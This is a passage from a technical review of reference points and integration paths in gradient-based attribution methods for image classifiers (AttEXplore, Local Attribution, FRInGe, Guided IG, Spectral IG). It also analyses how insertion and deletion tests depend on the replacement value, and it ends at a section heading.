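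Much of the improvement comes from choosing the best attack for each network. That choice gives an average gain in insertion score of 0.044, compared with about 0.021 if MIG were used on all five networks and 0.014 if GRA were. MIG would score 0.063 lower than AttEXplore on MaxViT-T, and GRA would score lower by the same amount on ViT-B/16. Zhu and colleagues chose the attacks using the same photographs and score that they then report. A user with a new network would have to repeat the comparison or guess which attack works best.

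Deletion scores also got worse on all five networks. On MaxViT-T, the insertion score rose by 0.049, but the deletion score rose from 0.129 to 0.175, so insertion minus deletion barely improved.

### Does transferability cause the gain?

Zhu and colleagues conclude that stronger transferability plays a key role, but they didn't measure it, which they could have done by counting how many of each attack's adversarial examples also fool the other four networks. They relied instead on what each attack was designed for, and attacks designed to transfer don't always score higher. SIA, a 2023 attack designed to improve transferability, has a lower insertion score than plain BIM on three of the five networks. On MaxViT-T, PGD beats every transferable attack they tested except GRA and AttEXplore's own. Seven of the nine attacks do worse than AttEXplore's own on every network.

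MIG does not fit their conclusion well. *Improving Integrated Gradient-Based Transferable Adversarial Examples by Refining the Integration Path* reports that attacks of this kind have limited transferability because they borrow IG from interpretability research without adapting it. Yet MIG gives the best insertion score on three of the five networks. The properties that make a gradient good for attribution may therefore differ from those that help it fool other networks.

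MIG also needs a reference point because it computes IG at every step, and adversarial methods were supposed to remove that need.

Averaging could explain the pattern better. AttEXplore, MIG and GRA all combine gradients from several inputs at each step, as SmoothGrad does, and this can smooth out noise in the heatmap whether or not the resulting example transfers. But SIA also averages over several transformed copies and does badly, so averaging can't be the whole explanation either. A fair test would let every attack compute the same number of gradients and measure both its transfer rate and its attribution scores.

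### Would shared features explain this network?

Transferability might not be desirable even if it did improve the scores. Suppose network A computes the score x₁ + 3x₂ and network B computes 3x₁ + x₂. The plain gradient of A gives x₂ three times as much credit as x₁. Averaging the gradients of both networks gives the two inputs equal credit, which is wrong for both networks. A developer who wants to know why ResNet50 predicted a cow in the image of sheep needs the attribution to highlight the black fleece, even if no other network would make that mistake.

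Zhu and colleagues could reply that we can learn little about the features the network normally relies on from a boundary placed by accident. This is a reasonable concern about adversarial examples, but an attribution should explain the network as it is, including its accidental boundaries. This objection applies less to their method than to their argument for it, because all the method's gradients come from the network being explained.

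Yavari and colleagues provide some evidence that the useful perturbations are specific to each network. Their method, FAMPE, splits the image's frequencies into a low and a high band, adds separate noise to each, and multiplies the low band by α and the high band by 1 − α. For each image, it sets the border between the bands so that the low band holds 90% of the image's energy, excluding overall brightness. They tried eleven values of α and kept the one with the best insertion score for each network. The pointing game score in the table is the share of photographs where the highest attribution falls inside a box drawn around the object, and a random map scores about 0.49.

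| Network | Best α | Insertion, AttEXplore | Insertion, FAMPE | Pointing game, AttEXplore | Pointing game, FAMPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.4 | 0.532 | 0.531 | 0.894 | 0.872 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.7 | 0.345 | 0.358 | 0.788 | 0.795 |
| VGG-16 | 0.8 | 0.280 | 0.291 | 0.785 | 0.778 |
| MaxViT-T | 0.1 | 0.383 | 0.442 | 0.644 | 0.692 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8 | 0.477 | 0.503 | 0.657 | 0.681 |

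The best value varies widely between models, and the differences don't follow the divide between convolutional networks and transformers. Choosing the worst value lowers the insertion score by 19% to 36% from its best. With the split switched off, FAMPE scored within 0.003 of AttEXplore, so the improvement comes from how it treats the two bands rather than from another difference in the code.

In the pointing game, only two of the differences are statistically significant: FAMPE is better on MaxViT-T and worse on Inception-v3. Yavari and colleagues also used a short insertion test to choose α separately for each photograph. This raised the insertion score on all five networks, but on two localisation measures it did better than the fixed α in three of ten comparisons and worse in one. They advise checking any method tuned on insertion with an independent measure. This advice applies to AttEXplore++,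 which has no such check, and to a 2026 extension of AttEXplore that, by their account, again changes how the attack computes its gradients but not the frequency noise.

### Local Attribution

*Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution over Global Exploration* addresses a different problem, which is that IG, AGI and MFABA may collect uninformative gradients at out-of-distribution images. The paper calls an image out-of-distribution if the network's decision for it differs from its decision for the original. In the paper's illustration, an attack produced such an image after about two steps, and any gradients collected after that would only add errors.

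It also raises the question of whether the remaining features can be judged once the important ones are gone. If an attack has already erased the cat from a photograph, it makes little sense to ask which parts of the background matter for "cat". Nobody knows in advance which features are important, so LA keeps all of them nearly unchanged. Zhu and colleagues describe another 2024 method from the group, Iterative Search Attribution, in which scaling parameters instead let features gain importance gradually over the iterations. This is meant to give the attributions a clearer hierarchy.

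LA allows each feature to move by at most εᵢ = xᵢ/s, where s is 20 in the experiments. A pixel with a value of 0.8 can therefore move by 0.04, and one with a value of 0.1 by 0.005. All images within these limits form the *local space*. The attribution of feature i is

LAᵢ(x) = E[(x̂ᵢ − x̃ᵢ) × ∂L(x̃; y)/∂x̃ᵢ]

Here x̃ is an image no more than half the allowed distance from x, x̂ is the result of one attack step from x̃, L is the loss for the original class y, and E is the average over many such images. The attack step is needed because, with random sampling alone, the increases and decreases in the loss over a symmetric neighbourhood would cancel to a first approximation.

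LA takes two kinds of step, each moving feature i by εᵢ/2:

- An *untargeted* step raises the loss for the original class.
- A *targeted* step lowers the loss for one of the other classes, starting with the most probable.

Untargeted and targeted steps are used together because their losses depend differently on the raw class scores. Suppose a network gives "sheep" a probability of 0.90, "cow" 0.08 and "dog" 0.02. The derivatives of the loss for "sheep" with respect to the three raw scores are −0.10, 0.08 and 0.02, so the gradient of the "dog" score contributes little to an untargeted step. For a step targeted at "dog", the derivatives are 0.90, 0.08 and −0.98.

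In practice, LA also uses attacks to sample the neighbourhood. It chooses each step's direction from the gradient at the previous image but always steps from the original photograph, so the images stay close to it. With 20 targeted classes and 20 rounds for each kind of step, an explanation takes about 420 gradients.

The published pseudocode differs from the formula. In a targeted step, it multiplies the movement by the gradient for the *target* class and subtracts the result. The movement and the gradient have the same sign in that step, so the pseudocode subtracts the size of the gradient. It does this for 20 classes after adding the size for one, so most attributions would be negative and the most sensitive pixels would rank last. The method's insertion scores are high, so the actual program probably does something else.

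### Is a changed decision the same as an unfamiliar image?

LA treats a sample as out-of-distribution when it doesn't keep the network's decision about the original input, which differs from the usual meaning of the term. A clear photograph of a cow is in distribution, although the network decides differently about it than about a photograph of a sheep. Unfamiliar images can also keep the original decision. In the paper's own example, the input is (6, 8, 6, 10), and IG with a zero reference point passes through the midpoint (3, 4, 3, 5). The paper counts this midpoint as out-of-distribution because it can't sustain the decision. But a linear classifier without a constant term gives the midpoint half the input's score, so the sign and the decision stay the same.

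Crossing the decision boundary also doesn't make gradients uninformative. For the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2, the gradient is (3, 4) on both sides. The gradient usually stays the same across the boundary in a ReLU network too, because the boundary normally runs through the interior of a linear region. BIG and AGI search for the boundary because they are designed to find the features that flip the decision. If they collect bad gradients, it is because they move too far from familiar images, and a change in the decision is a poor measure of that distance.

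FAMPE's results also count against a strict version of LA's argument. On MaxViT-T, the best setting multiplies the low frequencies by 0.1, which turns a photograph into something like a faint drawing of its edges. The network has probably seen few such images in training, yet their gradients gave better insertion and pointing-game scores than gradients from images with all frequencies at full strength.

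LA's neighbourhood isn't especially small, either. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a single step moves a medium grey value of 0.5 by 0.0125, or about three levels out of 255. Goodfellow and colleagues changed GoogLeNet's prediction with a change of one level. For a 224 × 224 photograph of that average brightness, LA's step has a Euclidean length of about 4.9, roughly nine times the average distance at which BIG found another class on a standard ImageNet network. The network probably classifies many images in LA's neighbourhood differently from the original, so LA collects gradients in what it defines as out-of-distribution space.

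The saturation problem returns when the neighbourhood is small compared with the distance to the boundary. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, LA uses only values between 1.9 and 2.1. The function is flat there, so x gets an attribution of 0. When the probabilities saturate, targeted steps help only if the raw scores still change with the input, as they do in the sheep example.

### Zero-valued features

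A feature whose value is 0 has an allowed range of 0/20 = 0, so it never moves and its attribution is exactly 0, however strongly the network responds to it. If 0 means black, LA can't mark the black skin of a killer whale. IG with a black reference image fails in the same way.

More generally, every attribution contains the factor xᵢ. For the linear score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2 at the input (2, 0.5), LA divides the credit between x₁ and x₂ in the ratio 3 × 2 to 4 × 0.5, or 75 to 25. IG gives the same split when its reference point is all zeros. For a linear model with positive weights and features, LA behaves as if it had a reference point at zero, although it has no explicit one.

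The result also depends on how the developer encodes the data. If pixel values run from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, as in the experiment by Kindermans and colleagues, xᵢ/s is negative for everything except white, and the definition makes no sense. Using the absolute value of xᵢ would fix this, but then white pixels, instead of black ones, couldn't be perturbed.

The paper justifies the proportional range by arguing that large feature values are less sensitive to change. In its experiments, this range gave better insertion and deletion scores than a constant one on every network. The scoring procedure may explain part of this advantage. If the insertion test starts from a black image, adding black pixels changes nothing, so ranking them last does not lower a method's score. Repeating the test from a white image would show how much of the advantage remains.

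The other ablations leave the main idea largely untested. Untargeted steps gave higher insertion scores than targeted ones, so the 20 targeted classes, which account for about 95% of the gradients, may add little. More sampling rounds raised the insertion score until it levelled off, but also worsened the deletion score. On Inception-v3, the insertion score peaked at s = 10, which allows each pixel to move by 10% of its value, and fell as the neighbourhood shrank further. This would be hard to reconcile with the view that closer samples are better, except that the pseudocode uses s for both the size of the neighbourhood and the number of target classes, so the experiment may have changed both at once.

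## Can the reference be set in the model's output, or the path be changed instead?

All the methods so far compare the explained input with a second input, which people often choose for the output it gives. Sundararajan and colleagues want an output near zero, and Morasso and colleagues want an undecided one. Another option is to fix the desired output and use an algorithm to find an input that produces it. It is also possible to keep the reference point and change the path from it to the explained input.

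### "No information" as a uniform prediction

According to *FRInGe*, Tan argued in 2023 that "no information" should mean maximum entropy in the network's output. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. For class probabilities p₁, p₂, … it is

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c, summed over all classes c

A prediction's entropy is 0 when one class has a probability of 1 and largest when all classes are equally likely. With two classes, the prediction (0.9, 0.1) has an entropy of about 0.33, and (0.5, 0.5) has the maximum, about 0.69. On ImageNet, the maximum-entropy prediction gives each of the 1,000 classes a probability of 0.001.

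This reference doesn't require a colour, a blur or a collection of healthy patients, and it means the same thing for photographs and brain scans. It also fits the view that a reference point defines the question being asked. To ask why the network predicted "sheep" rather than "cow", for example, one can replace the uniform target with a prediction that favours "cow" or with a tie between the two.

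However, a uniform prediction means only that the network has no preference. A network that separates sheep from cows can be undecided about a blank picture and also about a picture of both animals, which contains plenty of information but favors neither class.

### How FRInGe follows a path between predictions

Fisher–Rao Integrated Gradients (FRInGe), a method from 2026, uses the uniform prediction as its target and also plans the way there:

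1. *Set the target.* Compute the network's prediction for the explained input and take the uniform prediction as the target.
2. *Connect the predictions.* Find the shortest path between them, measured by the Fisher–Rao distance, and mark T evenly spaced waypoints on it.
3. *Search for inputs.* Starting from the explained input, change it so that the prediction moves towards the first waypoint. Then aim for the second waypoint, and so on.
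4. *Limit each step.* Shorten any step that would change the prediction or the input too much.
5. *Integrate.* Add up the gradients of the class's raw score along the inputs visited, using the trapezoid rule. Reverse the sign, because the search moves away from the explained input.

The path in step 2 is easy to compute. If we take the square root of every probability in a prediction, the squares of these roots add up to 1, so the prediction becomes a point on a sphere, or on a circle if there are only two classes. The shortest path between two predictions is the arc between their points, and squaring the coordinates of any point on the arc turns it back into a prediction.

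Suppose the network predicts (0.9, 0.1). The square roots of these probabilities are about (0.949, 0.316), a point at 18.4° on the circle. For the uniform prediction (0.5, 0.5), the square roots are (0.707, 0.707), at 45°. The point halfway between them on the circle, at 31.7°, is (0.851, 0.526), and squaring its coordinates gives about (0.72, 0.28). The midpoint of a straight line between the two predictions is (0.70, 0.30).

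The arc's midpoint is closer to the start because the Fisher–Rao distance gives more weight to changes near certainty. It multiplies a small change in probability by 1/√(p(1 − p)), so a change of 0.01 is about 1.7 times as long at 0.9 as at 0.5. The first half of the path therefore covers 0.18 of the drop in probability and the second half 0.22.

The number of waypoints is D/√(2τ), rounded up. D is the Fisher–Rao distance, which equals twice the angle in radians, and τ is the largest change in prediction that one step should make, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the example, D is 0.93, so τ = 0.05 gives three waypoints: (0.79, 0.21), (0.65, 0.35) and (0.5, 0.5). With the same τ, a nearly certain prediction over 1,000 classes needs ten waypoints, because D is about 3.08. The published setting for ResNet-18 is much finer, with τ = 0.0003 and up to about 125 steps per image.

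### The search and its smoothing terms

The waypoints are predictions, so FRInGe still has to find an input for each. At each step it solves

(G + λI)v = g

and moves the input against v. Here g is the gradient of the mismatch between the current prediction and the next waypoint, and G measures how strongly small changes to the input affect the prediction. Solving for v shortens the step in directions where the prediction reacts strongly. The constant λ keeps v from becoming huge in directions where the prediction hardly reacts.

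FRInGe adds two smoothing terms for images. One penalises steps that differ sharply between neighbouring pixels, and the other pushes the image itself towards smoothness. They are meant to keep the search from changing the prediction with a faint adversarial pattern. In a ResNet-18 example, a version without G or smoothing raised the entropy substantially, but the images still looked much like the original and the heatmap was speckled.

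FRInGe also limits the Euclidean length of each step, because the limit τ on the predicted change is not enough to control the steps. Where the prediction is only weakly sensitive to the image, a tiny change in output can require a large change in the image. In one example, a single step reached a length of about 50, and the gradients can vary a great deal over such a distance. The length limit ranges from 0.61 on ResNet-18 to 24.18 on Inception-v3.

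### Many inputs give the same prediction

Many inputs can produce the same specified output. For example, a two-class network with raw scores 2x₁ − x₂ and 0 gives both classes the same score wherever 2x₁ = x₂. Without smoothing, FRInGe moves along the gradient (2, −1) toward the nearest such point, which is also the one Morasso and colleagues recommend. If it gets there, it gives x₁ four times as much credit as x₂ for both of the inputs (3, 1) and (0, −5).

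Very different inputs can therefore still get identical explanations with a uniform target. Adding a smoothing term can move the endpoint, but that term then determines which image with uniform output serves as the reference. Because the term favours smooth images, FRInGe partly brings back the blurred reference.

The test by Kindermans and colleagues, which shifts all the data and adjusts the network to match, shows this. Without smoothing, FRInGe's steps depend only on the network's gradients and predictions, so the whole path shifts with the data and the attributions stay the same for the uniform, checkerboard and cat shifts. With smoothing, a uniform shift still leaves the attributions unchanged, at least away from the image's edges. But a checkerboard shift makes the image rougher, so the search would start to smooth the pattern away, and the pattern could then appear in the attributions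 even though the predictions had not changed.

FRInGe does solve the hidden-colour problem, because its steps don't depend on how far a pixel is from black.

### Where the search ends

FRInGe's attributions add up to the difference between the class's raw score at the explained input and at the endpoint the search reached. This form of completeness holds even if the prediction at the endpoint is far from uniform, so *FRInGe* measures completeness error and distance from uniform separately. The completeness error is the gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in score, as a fraction of that change. The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the prediction at the endpoint from uniform, which is 0 if the search reaches its target.

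| Network | Completeness error with length limit | Completeness error without it | Divergence from uniform without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.011 | 0.078 | 0.148 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.417 | 0.535 | 2.435 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.184 | 0.313 | 1.439 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.208 | 0.239 | 1.161 |
| VGG-19 | 0.014 | 0.258 | 0.188 |

A network that spread its prediction evenly over about 88 of the 1,000 classes and gave the rest nothing would have a divergence of 2.435. So on ResNet-50, the search typically ends far from the uniform prediction that was supposed to represent no information. The length limit reduces the completeness error but tends to leave the final prediction even farther from uniform, because shorter steps make less progress.

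ResNet-50 also has a completeness error of 42% with the limit on, while Sundararajan and colleagues aimed for 5% with IG. ResNet-50 takes fewer steps because its τ is about nine times ResNet-18's, and this may explain part of the error. On ResNet-18 and VGG-19 the error is small, so the attributions at least accurately reflect the path taken.

FRInGe replaces the choice of a reference image with six settings: τ, λ, two further step limits and the strengths of the two smoothing terms. An automatic search chose their values separately for each network, using a score that combined insertion, deletion and a third measure. The length limit and the smoothing strength affected that score most. The search used some of the same images as the final tests, so the published scores may be somewhat better than FRInGe would achieve on new images.

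### What the ablations support

The next table gives insertion scores for FRInGe with parts removed, and for FRInGe-B, a variant that needs less computation. Each value is an average over about 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Network | Neither G nor smoothing | G only | G and image smoothing | Full FRInGe | FRInGe-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.358 | 0.347 | 0.409 | 0.492 | 0.541 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.415 | 0.403 | 0.560 | 0.581 | 0.618 |
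| ResNet-101 | 0.499 | 0.488 | 0.595 | 0.641 | 0.687 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.531 | 0.519 | 0.666 | 0.681 | 0.708 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.580 | 0.557 | 0.672 | 0.709 | 0.723 |
| VGG-19 | 0.389 | 0.382 | 0.444 | 0.503 | 0.485 |

Adding G without smoothing slightly lowered the score and slightly worsened deletion on all six networks. The differences are small compared with the uncertainty, and each version had its own settings, but they provide no evidence that the Fisher–Rao geometry helps by itself. The improvement appears when smoothing is added.

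It is still unclear whether the geometry helps once smoothing is present, because *FRInGe* shows a version with smoothing but without G for only one image. All versions also follow the same waypoints towards a uniform prediction, so the experiment can't show whether the uniform target is better than another. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the photograph, which could favour a method that smooths the image along its path, much as the blurred reference did well in the blurring test of Sturmfels and colleagues.

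### A cheaper variant with two classes

FRInGe is slow because computing the effect of G requires repeated passes through the network. With the published settings, it took 44 to 319 seconds per image on a fast graphics processor, 5 to 22 times as long as IG with 300 steps.

FRInGe-B merges all classes except the explained one into a single class. On ImageNet, its target is a probability of 0.001 for the explained class and 0.999 for the rest together, which is what a uniform prediction becomes after merging. The prediction can then change in only one way, so G contains a single direction, the gradient of the log-odds between the explained class and the rest. Without smoothing, every step follows that gradient, and FRInGe-B needs no repeated passes to find it.

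In a test on 64 photographs with coarse settings, FRInGe-B took 0.59 seconds per image and FRInGe took 6.5. But FRInGe-B approximated the integral poorly, with a completeness error of 0.478, compared with 0.055 for FRInGe.

The target also no longer requires the network to favor no class. An image that gets 0.001 for "sheep" and 0.999 for "cow" meets it exactly, and if that image resembles the original photograph, it is an adversarial example. FRInGe-B still had better insertion and deletion scores than FRInGe on five of the six networks. The two methods had separately chosen settings, so this doesn't isolate the effect of merging the classes, but it makes it doubtful that good scores depend on a prediction that favors no class.

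### Guided Integrated Gradients

A method can also keep the reference point and change only the path. The attributions then add up to the same total as in IG, but are divided differently among the features.

In *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues changed the path to reduce noise in heatmaps. They observed that most of the gradient along IG's straight path points in directions other than that of the path. Pixels that contribute nothing to the change in output can therefore collect large positive and negative attributions. These often don't cancel out over the whole path, because gradients at different points on it tend to be similar.

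Guided IG starts at the reference point. At each step, it takes the pixels that have not yet reached their values in the explained image, selects the 10% with the smallest absolute gradients, and moves only those towards their final values. It repeats this until all pixels have reached them. Pixels with large gradients therefore move later, when their gradients may have shrunk. A pixel that already matches the reference point never moves, so a black pixel still gets an attribution of 0 with a black reference.

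Guided IG's path can move far from the straight line, through images in which some pixels have reached their final values and others are still black. To limit this, the user can add anchors, which are points on the straight line that the path must pass through. With many anchors, Guided IG approaches IG.

Choosing the path this way can make the attributions depend even more on the reference point. Suppose the model computes x₁·x₂ and the input is (1, 2). At the reference point (0.1, 0), the gradient for x₁ is 0, so x₁ moves first and gets no credit, and x₂ then gets all of it. If the reference point is (0, 0.1) instead, x₂ moves first and x₁ gets all the credit.

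| Reference point | IG | Guided IG |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0 and 2 |
| (0, 0.1) | 1.05 and 0.95 | 2 and 0 |
| (0, 4) | 3 and −1 | 2 and 0 |

IG gives nearly the same attributions for the first two reference points, while Guided IG moves all the attribution from one feature to the other. Guided IG looks more sensible in the last row because it avoids the negative attribution.

Kapishnikov and colleagues compared three choices of reference on real networks: a black image, a black and a white image with their attributions averaged, and two random images with their attributions averaged. They measured how well the attributions matched regions that people had marked. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

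| Images | Method | Black | Black and white | Two random images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | IG | 0.655 | 0.667 | 0.689 |
| ImageNet | Guided IG, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.738 | 0.722 |
| ImageNet | Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.714 | 0.704 |
| Retina scans | IG | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.791 |
| Retina scans | Guided IG, no anchors | 0.619 | 0.544 | 0.510 |
| Retina scans | Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.863 | 0.850 | 0.792 |

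Guided IG's scores vary somewhat less than IG's on the two photograph collections, ImageNet and Open Images, but more on the retina scans. On the scans, Guided IG without anchors is barely better than chance when the references are random. The claim that it performs well whatever the reference therefore holds for the photographs but not for the scans, although there were only 165 scans.

Kapishnikov and colleagues also tested paths that go from an image through two random points and back. They argued that every pixel should get 0 on such a path, because every route has a reverse route that cancels it. Guided IG's squared error was roughly a fifth to a quarter of IG's. The test requires no human annotations, but it favors methods with smaller attributions, and a method that always returned 0 would have zero error.

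### Staying close to the data or to the input

IG's straight path also crosses unfamiliar images, such as very dark copies of a photograph. Manifold Integrated Gradients, a 2024 method, replaces this path with one through images that a generative model can produce. The model, such as a variational autoencoder, turns the reference point and the input into short codes, and the new path runs between them. If the generative model is good, every image on the path looks like training data, so the network's gradients should be more informative.

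The reference point and the question it represents stay the same in principle, but in practice the path may join slightly different images. In the version that *FRInGe* tested, both endpoints were the autoencoder's reconstructions, so any details the autoencoder could not reproduce were also missing from the image being explained. A black image is unlike most training photographs, so a model trained on photographs may reconstruct it badly. The method thus makes attributions depend less on unfamiliar images but more on a second network.

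Geodesic Integrated Gradients (2025) looks for the shortest path between the same two endpoints without using a generative model. It measures distance by how strongly the explained network reacts to changes in the input. Blur Integrated Gradients replaces the reference point with a heavily blurred copy of the input, which it gradually sharpens along the path. The user picks the maximum blur instead of a colour, and the objections to a blurred reference apply.

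Local path integration, from 2023, uses shorter paths. It draws its reference points from a distribution around the explained input and averages over the paths from them, so it does not keep the original reference point either. Its paths avoid distant images, but someone has to decide what counts as local, and a short path can miss the change in output if the network is saturated around the input.

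### From coarse structure to fine detail

Spectral Integrated Gradients (2026) keeps the reference point and changes the order in which parts of the picture appear along the path. It treats the difference between input and reference, x − x′, as a table of numbers and uses singular value decomposition to split it into a sum of simple patterns, each a column multiplied by a row. The strongest patterns usually contain a photograph's coarse structure, and the weakest contain fine texture and noise.

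The strongest pattern enters during the first 40% of the path. A pattern half as strong enters between 30% and 70%, and the weakest patterns enter during the last 40%. The overlap setting determines these windows, and at its maximum value all patterns enter together, which makes the method equivalent to IG. The path depends only on the input and the reference point, so one decomposition per colour channel is enough and the method needs little more computation than IG.

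How much this changes the dependence on the reference point varies with the layout of the picture. If x₁ and x₂ are neighbouring pixels in a picture with a single row, their difference from the reference contains only one pattern. The path is then a straight line, and for x₁·x₂ the attributions are exactly those of IG. Now put the same two pixels on the diagonal of a 2 × 2 picture whose other two pixels never change. The difference splits into two patterns, one for each pixel, and the pixel that changes more goes first:

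| Reference point | IG | Spectral Integrated Gradients, diagonal pixels |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.9 and 1.1 | 1.77 and 0.23 |
| (0, 0.1) | 1.05 and 0.95 | 1.92 and 0.08 |
| (0, 4) | 3 and −1 | 2.06 and −0.06 |

The attributions vary much less between these three reference points than IG's do. But this stability comes from moving x₂ first because it changes more, and nothing in the product x₁·x₂ justifies that order. With the reference point (1, 0), x₁ doesn't move and gets an attribution of 0, so the attributions still depend on the reference point.

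In larger pictures, the decomposition can also give attribution to pixels that match the reference. Take a 2 × 2 picture with three white pixels and one black one, and a black reference. The strongest pattern brightens all four pixels, and the weaker one then darkens the black one again. That pixel rises to about 0.41 and returns to 0, so it can receive a nonzero attribution if the gradient differs between its rise and its fall. This partly removes the hidden-colour problem, but the brightening depends on the other pixels in the picture rather than on how black affects the network's output.

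The decomposition is optimal in that, for any number of patterns, the strongest ones reproduce the difference with the smallest squared error. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* cautions that this does not make the attributions more faithful to the network, which must be tested by experiment. Across zero, average and blurred references on ResNet18, the score for Spectral Integrated Gradients varied by only about 0.03, compared with about 0.15 for IG. This is the best evidence for any of these paths that a user's choice of reference matters less, though heatmaps can differ even when average scores are similar.

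### Changing the weights instead

Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients, the variant from Myana and colleagues without the factor x − x′, keeps both the reference point and the straight path. The entropy in its name refers to how evenly the method spreads credit over the features, not how uncertain the prediction is. Myana and colleagues designed it mainly to keep heatmaps stable when the input changes slightly, but they also tested it with twelve reference points on two networks.

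The five constant references (black, white, a random colour, the mean colour and the median colour) gave similar results, as one would expect from a method that no longer multiplies by the distance from the reference colour. On ResNet101, insertion scores ranged from 0.482 to 0.492, and overlap with the object's outline ranged from 0.156 to 0.162. However, the ResNet101 heatmaps were over 100 times as sensitive to small changes in the input with a random colour for each image as with black.

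Other references had a larger effect. Using normally distributed noise as the reference cut the overlap from 0.132 to 0.032 on EVA-02, a vision transformer, but made almost no difference on ResNet101.

Some of the steadiness may also come from weights that react weakly to the gradients. With the recommended setting, a pixel with a gradient of 0.1 gets only 0.3% more credit at that step than a pixel with a gradient of 0. If all pixels got equal credit, the heatmap would explain nothing, and only its total could change with the reference point. The insertion scores show that the ranking of the pixels still carries information. But Myana and colleagues did not run IG with the same twelve references, so their experiment can't show how much of the dependence on the reference point the new weights remove.

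## How can one tell whether a method has reduced the problem?

Most of the evidence for the methods so far consists of insertion and deletion scores. These tests also depend on a reference point, the value that replaces a removed pixel. The choice of this value can change which attribution scores best even in a linear model, where nothing saturates and the path makes no difference.

Take the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2 again, which is 6 at the input (2, 0.5). Replacing x₁ by 0 lowers the score by 6 and replacing x₂ by 0 lowers it by 2, so x₁ looks more important. Now use 2 as the replacement for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Replacing x₁ changes nothing, because x₁ is already 2, while replacing x₂ still lowers the score by 2. This time x₂ looks more important. *Back to the Baseline* defines the deletion score as the sum of the model's outputs after each removal, which gives the following results (lower is better):

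| Replacement | Remove x₁ first | Remove x₂ first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for both | 0 − 2 = −2 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| 2 for x₁, 0 for x₂ | 6 + 4 = 10 | 4 + 4 = 8 |

IG with an all-zero reference attributes 6 to x₁ and 2 to x₂, so it does better than the plain gradient, (3, 4), on the first test and worse on the second.

In any linear model, replacing feature i with the value rᵢ lowers the model's output by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), which is also IG's attribution for that feature when r is the reference point. A deletion test that uses r as the replacement therefore gives IG with reference r the best possible score, so the test cannot show that any other reference point is better.

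*Back to the Baseline* proves a similar result for several methods. When 0 replaces the removed features, the best deletion scores go to IG with a zero reference, gradient times input, RISE, and occlusion, which replaces one feature at a time and records the drop. The feature removed first stays removed in every later step, so its effect is counted most often in the sum, and the features with the largest effects should be removed first.

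The paper also claims that the plain gradient is best when the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature, but its proof of this has a sign error. The noise averages 0.5, so adding it to a feature with a positive weight raises the score. Starting with the smallest weight therefore gives the lowest sum, and this is the reverse of the gradient's order. In the example, the gradient's order gives 8 + 9.5 = 17.5 on average and the opposite order gives 17. The broader conclusion still holds, because the best order under this test depends only on the weights, not on the input.

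### Eleven replacement values on ImageNet

*Back to the Baseline*, published in December 2025 from a manuscript dated June 2024, repeats the comparison on a real network. It scored 14,000 explanations of a ResNet50's predictions, from more than a dozen attribution methods, with 11 kinds of replacement:

- *One colour:* zero, a random colour, the average or median colour of the dataset, or the average colour of the photograph.
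- *Noise:* uniform or normally distributed.
- *Shuffled pixels:* from the whole photograph or from the neighbourhood.
- *Scrambled frequencies:* the photograph's wave patterns with either their strengths or their positions mixed up.

The deletion ranking of the methods changed a lot from one replacement to another, while the insertion ranking was much steadier. On a vision transformer, with 9 replacements and 6,000 explanations, the deletion ranking was just as unstable, and the insertion ranking varied more than on the ResNet50.

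The paper argues that insertion's steadiness comes from a flaw in the test and is not a reason to prefer it. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement pixels, which is unlike anything in the training data. A method then scores well if the first few pixels it restores bring the image closer to the training data, whatever the replacement was. To check this, the paper used the network's internal features to measure how far each partly replaced image lies from the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, while 80% of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly normal.

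The shape of the curves explains part of that contrast. A good deletion curve drops early, so nearly all of its area lies over images that have lost only a few pixels. Those images remain familiar, but the deletion score then depends little on how a method ranks the rest of the picture.

Subtracting one score from the other doesn't solve the problem. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff proposed this in 2024 as Symmetric Relevance Gain and reported more consistent rankings. The calculation is the same as DiffID, on which IG's score nearly doubled when its reference changed from zero to a blurred image. *Back to the Baseline* tested the subtraction with 12 methods and 10 replacements and found that the ranking still depended on the replacement. The paper attributes the more consistent rankings reported in 2024 to a choice of replacements that remove little information.

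### A blank image made for one network

A good replacement should remove information while keeping the image similar to the training data, but none of the eleven replacements tested did both. Replacements that lowered the network's raw class scores more also pushed the images further from the training data. When a ResNet50 was given supposedly blank images containing only the replacement, it predicted a class with high confidence for most of the eight kinds tested.

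A generative model could fill the gaps with something realistic, but this can put the removed evidence back. Suppose a network recognises a husky by the snow behind it. A correct attribution marks the snow and the test removes it, but the generator fills in new snow based on the rest of the image. The prediction doesn't change, so the correct attribution gets a bad score. In another example from the paper, one method chose pixels at random and another chose them in a structured way, but the generator restored nearly the same picture for both, so their deletion scores would have been about equal.

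*Back to the Baseline* proposes one replacement image per network, used for every photograph. An optimiser searches for an image that brings all activations in the layer before the output as close to 0 as possible, so that only the last layer's biases produce the class scores. To keep the image from looking like static, the optimiser fixes the strength of each wave pattern at its dataset average and changes only the positions of the waves. The images for nine networks trained on ImageNet look very different from each other.

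This image achieved a better trade-off than the other replacements. However, the search minimises the activations that produce the class scores, and the test of information removal measures those same scores, so much of the image's success on that test follows from how it was made. The familiarity measure also uses the network's features, and an image whose features are all 0 can't be very far from a training image whose features are small. The result is stronger evidence that the optimiser works than that tests using this image rank attribution methods correctly. Swapping half of a photograph's pixels for this image also still leaves visible seams.

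### Twelve methods on the same photographs

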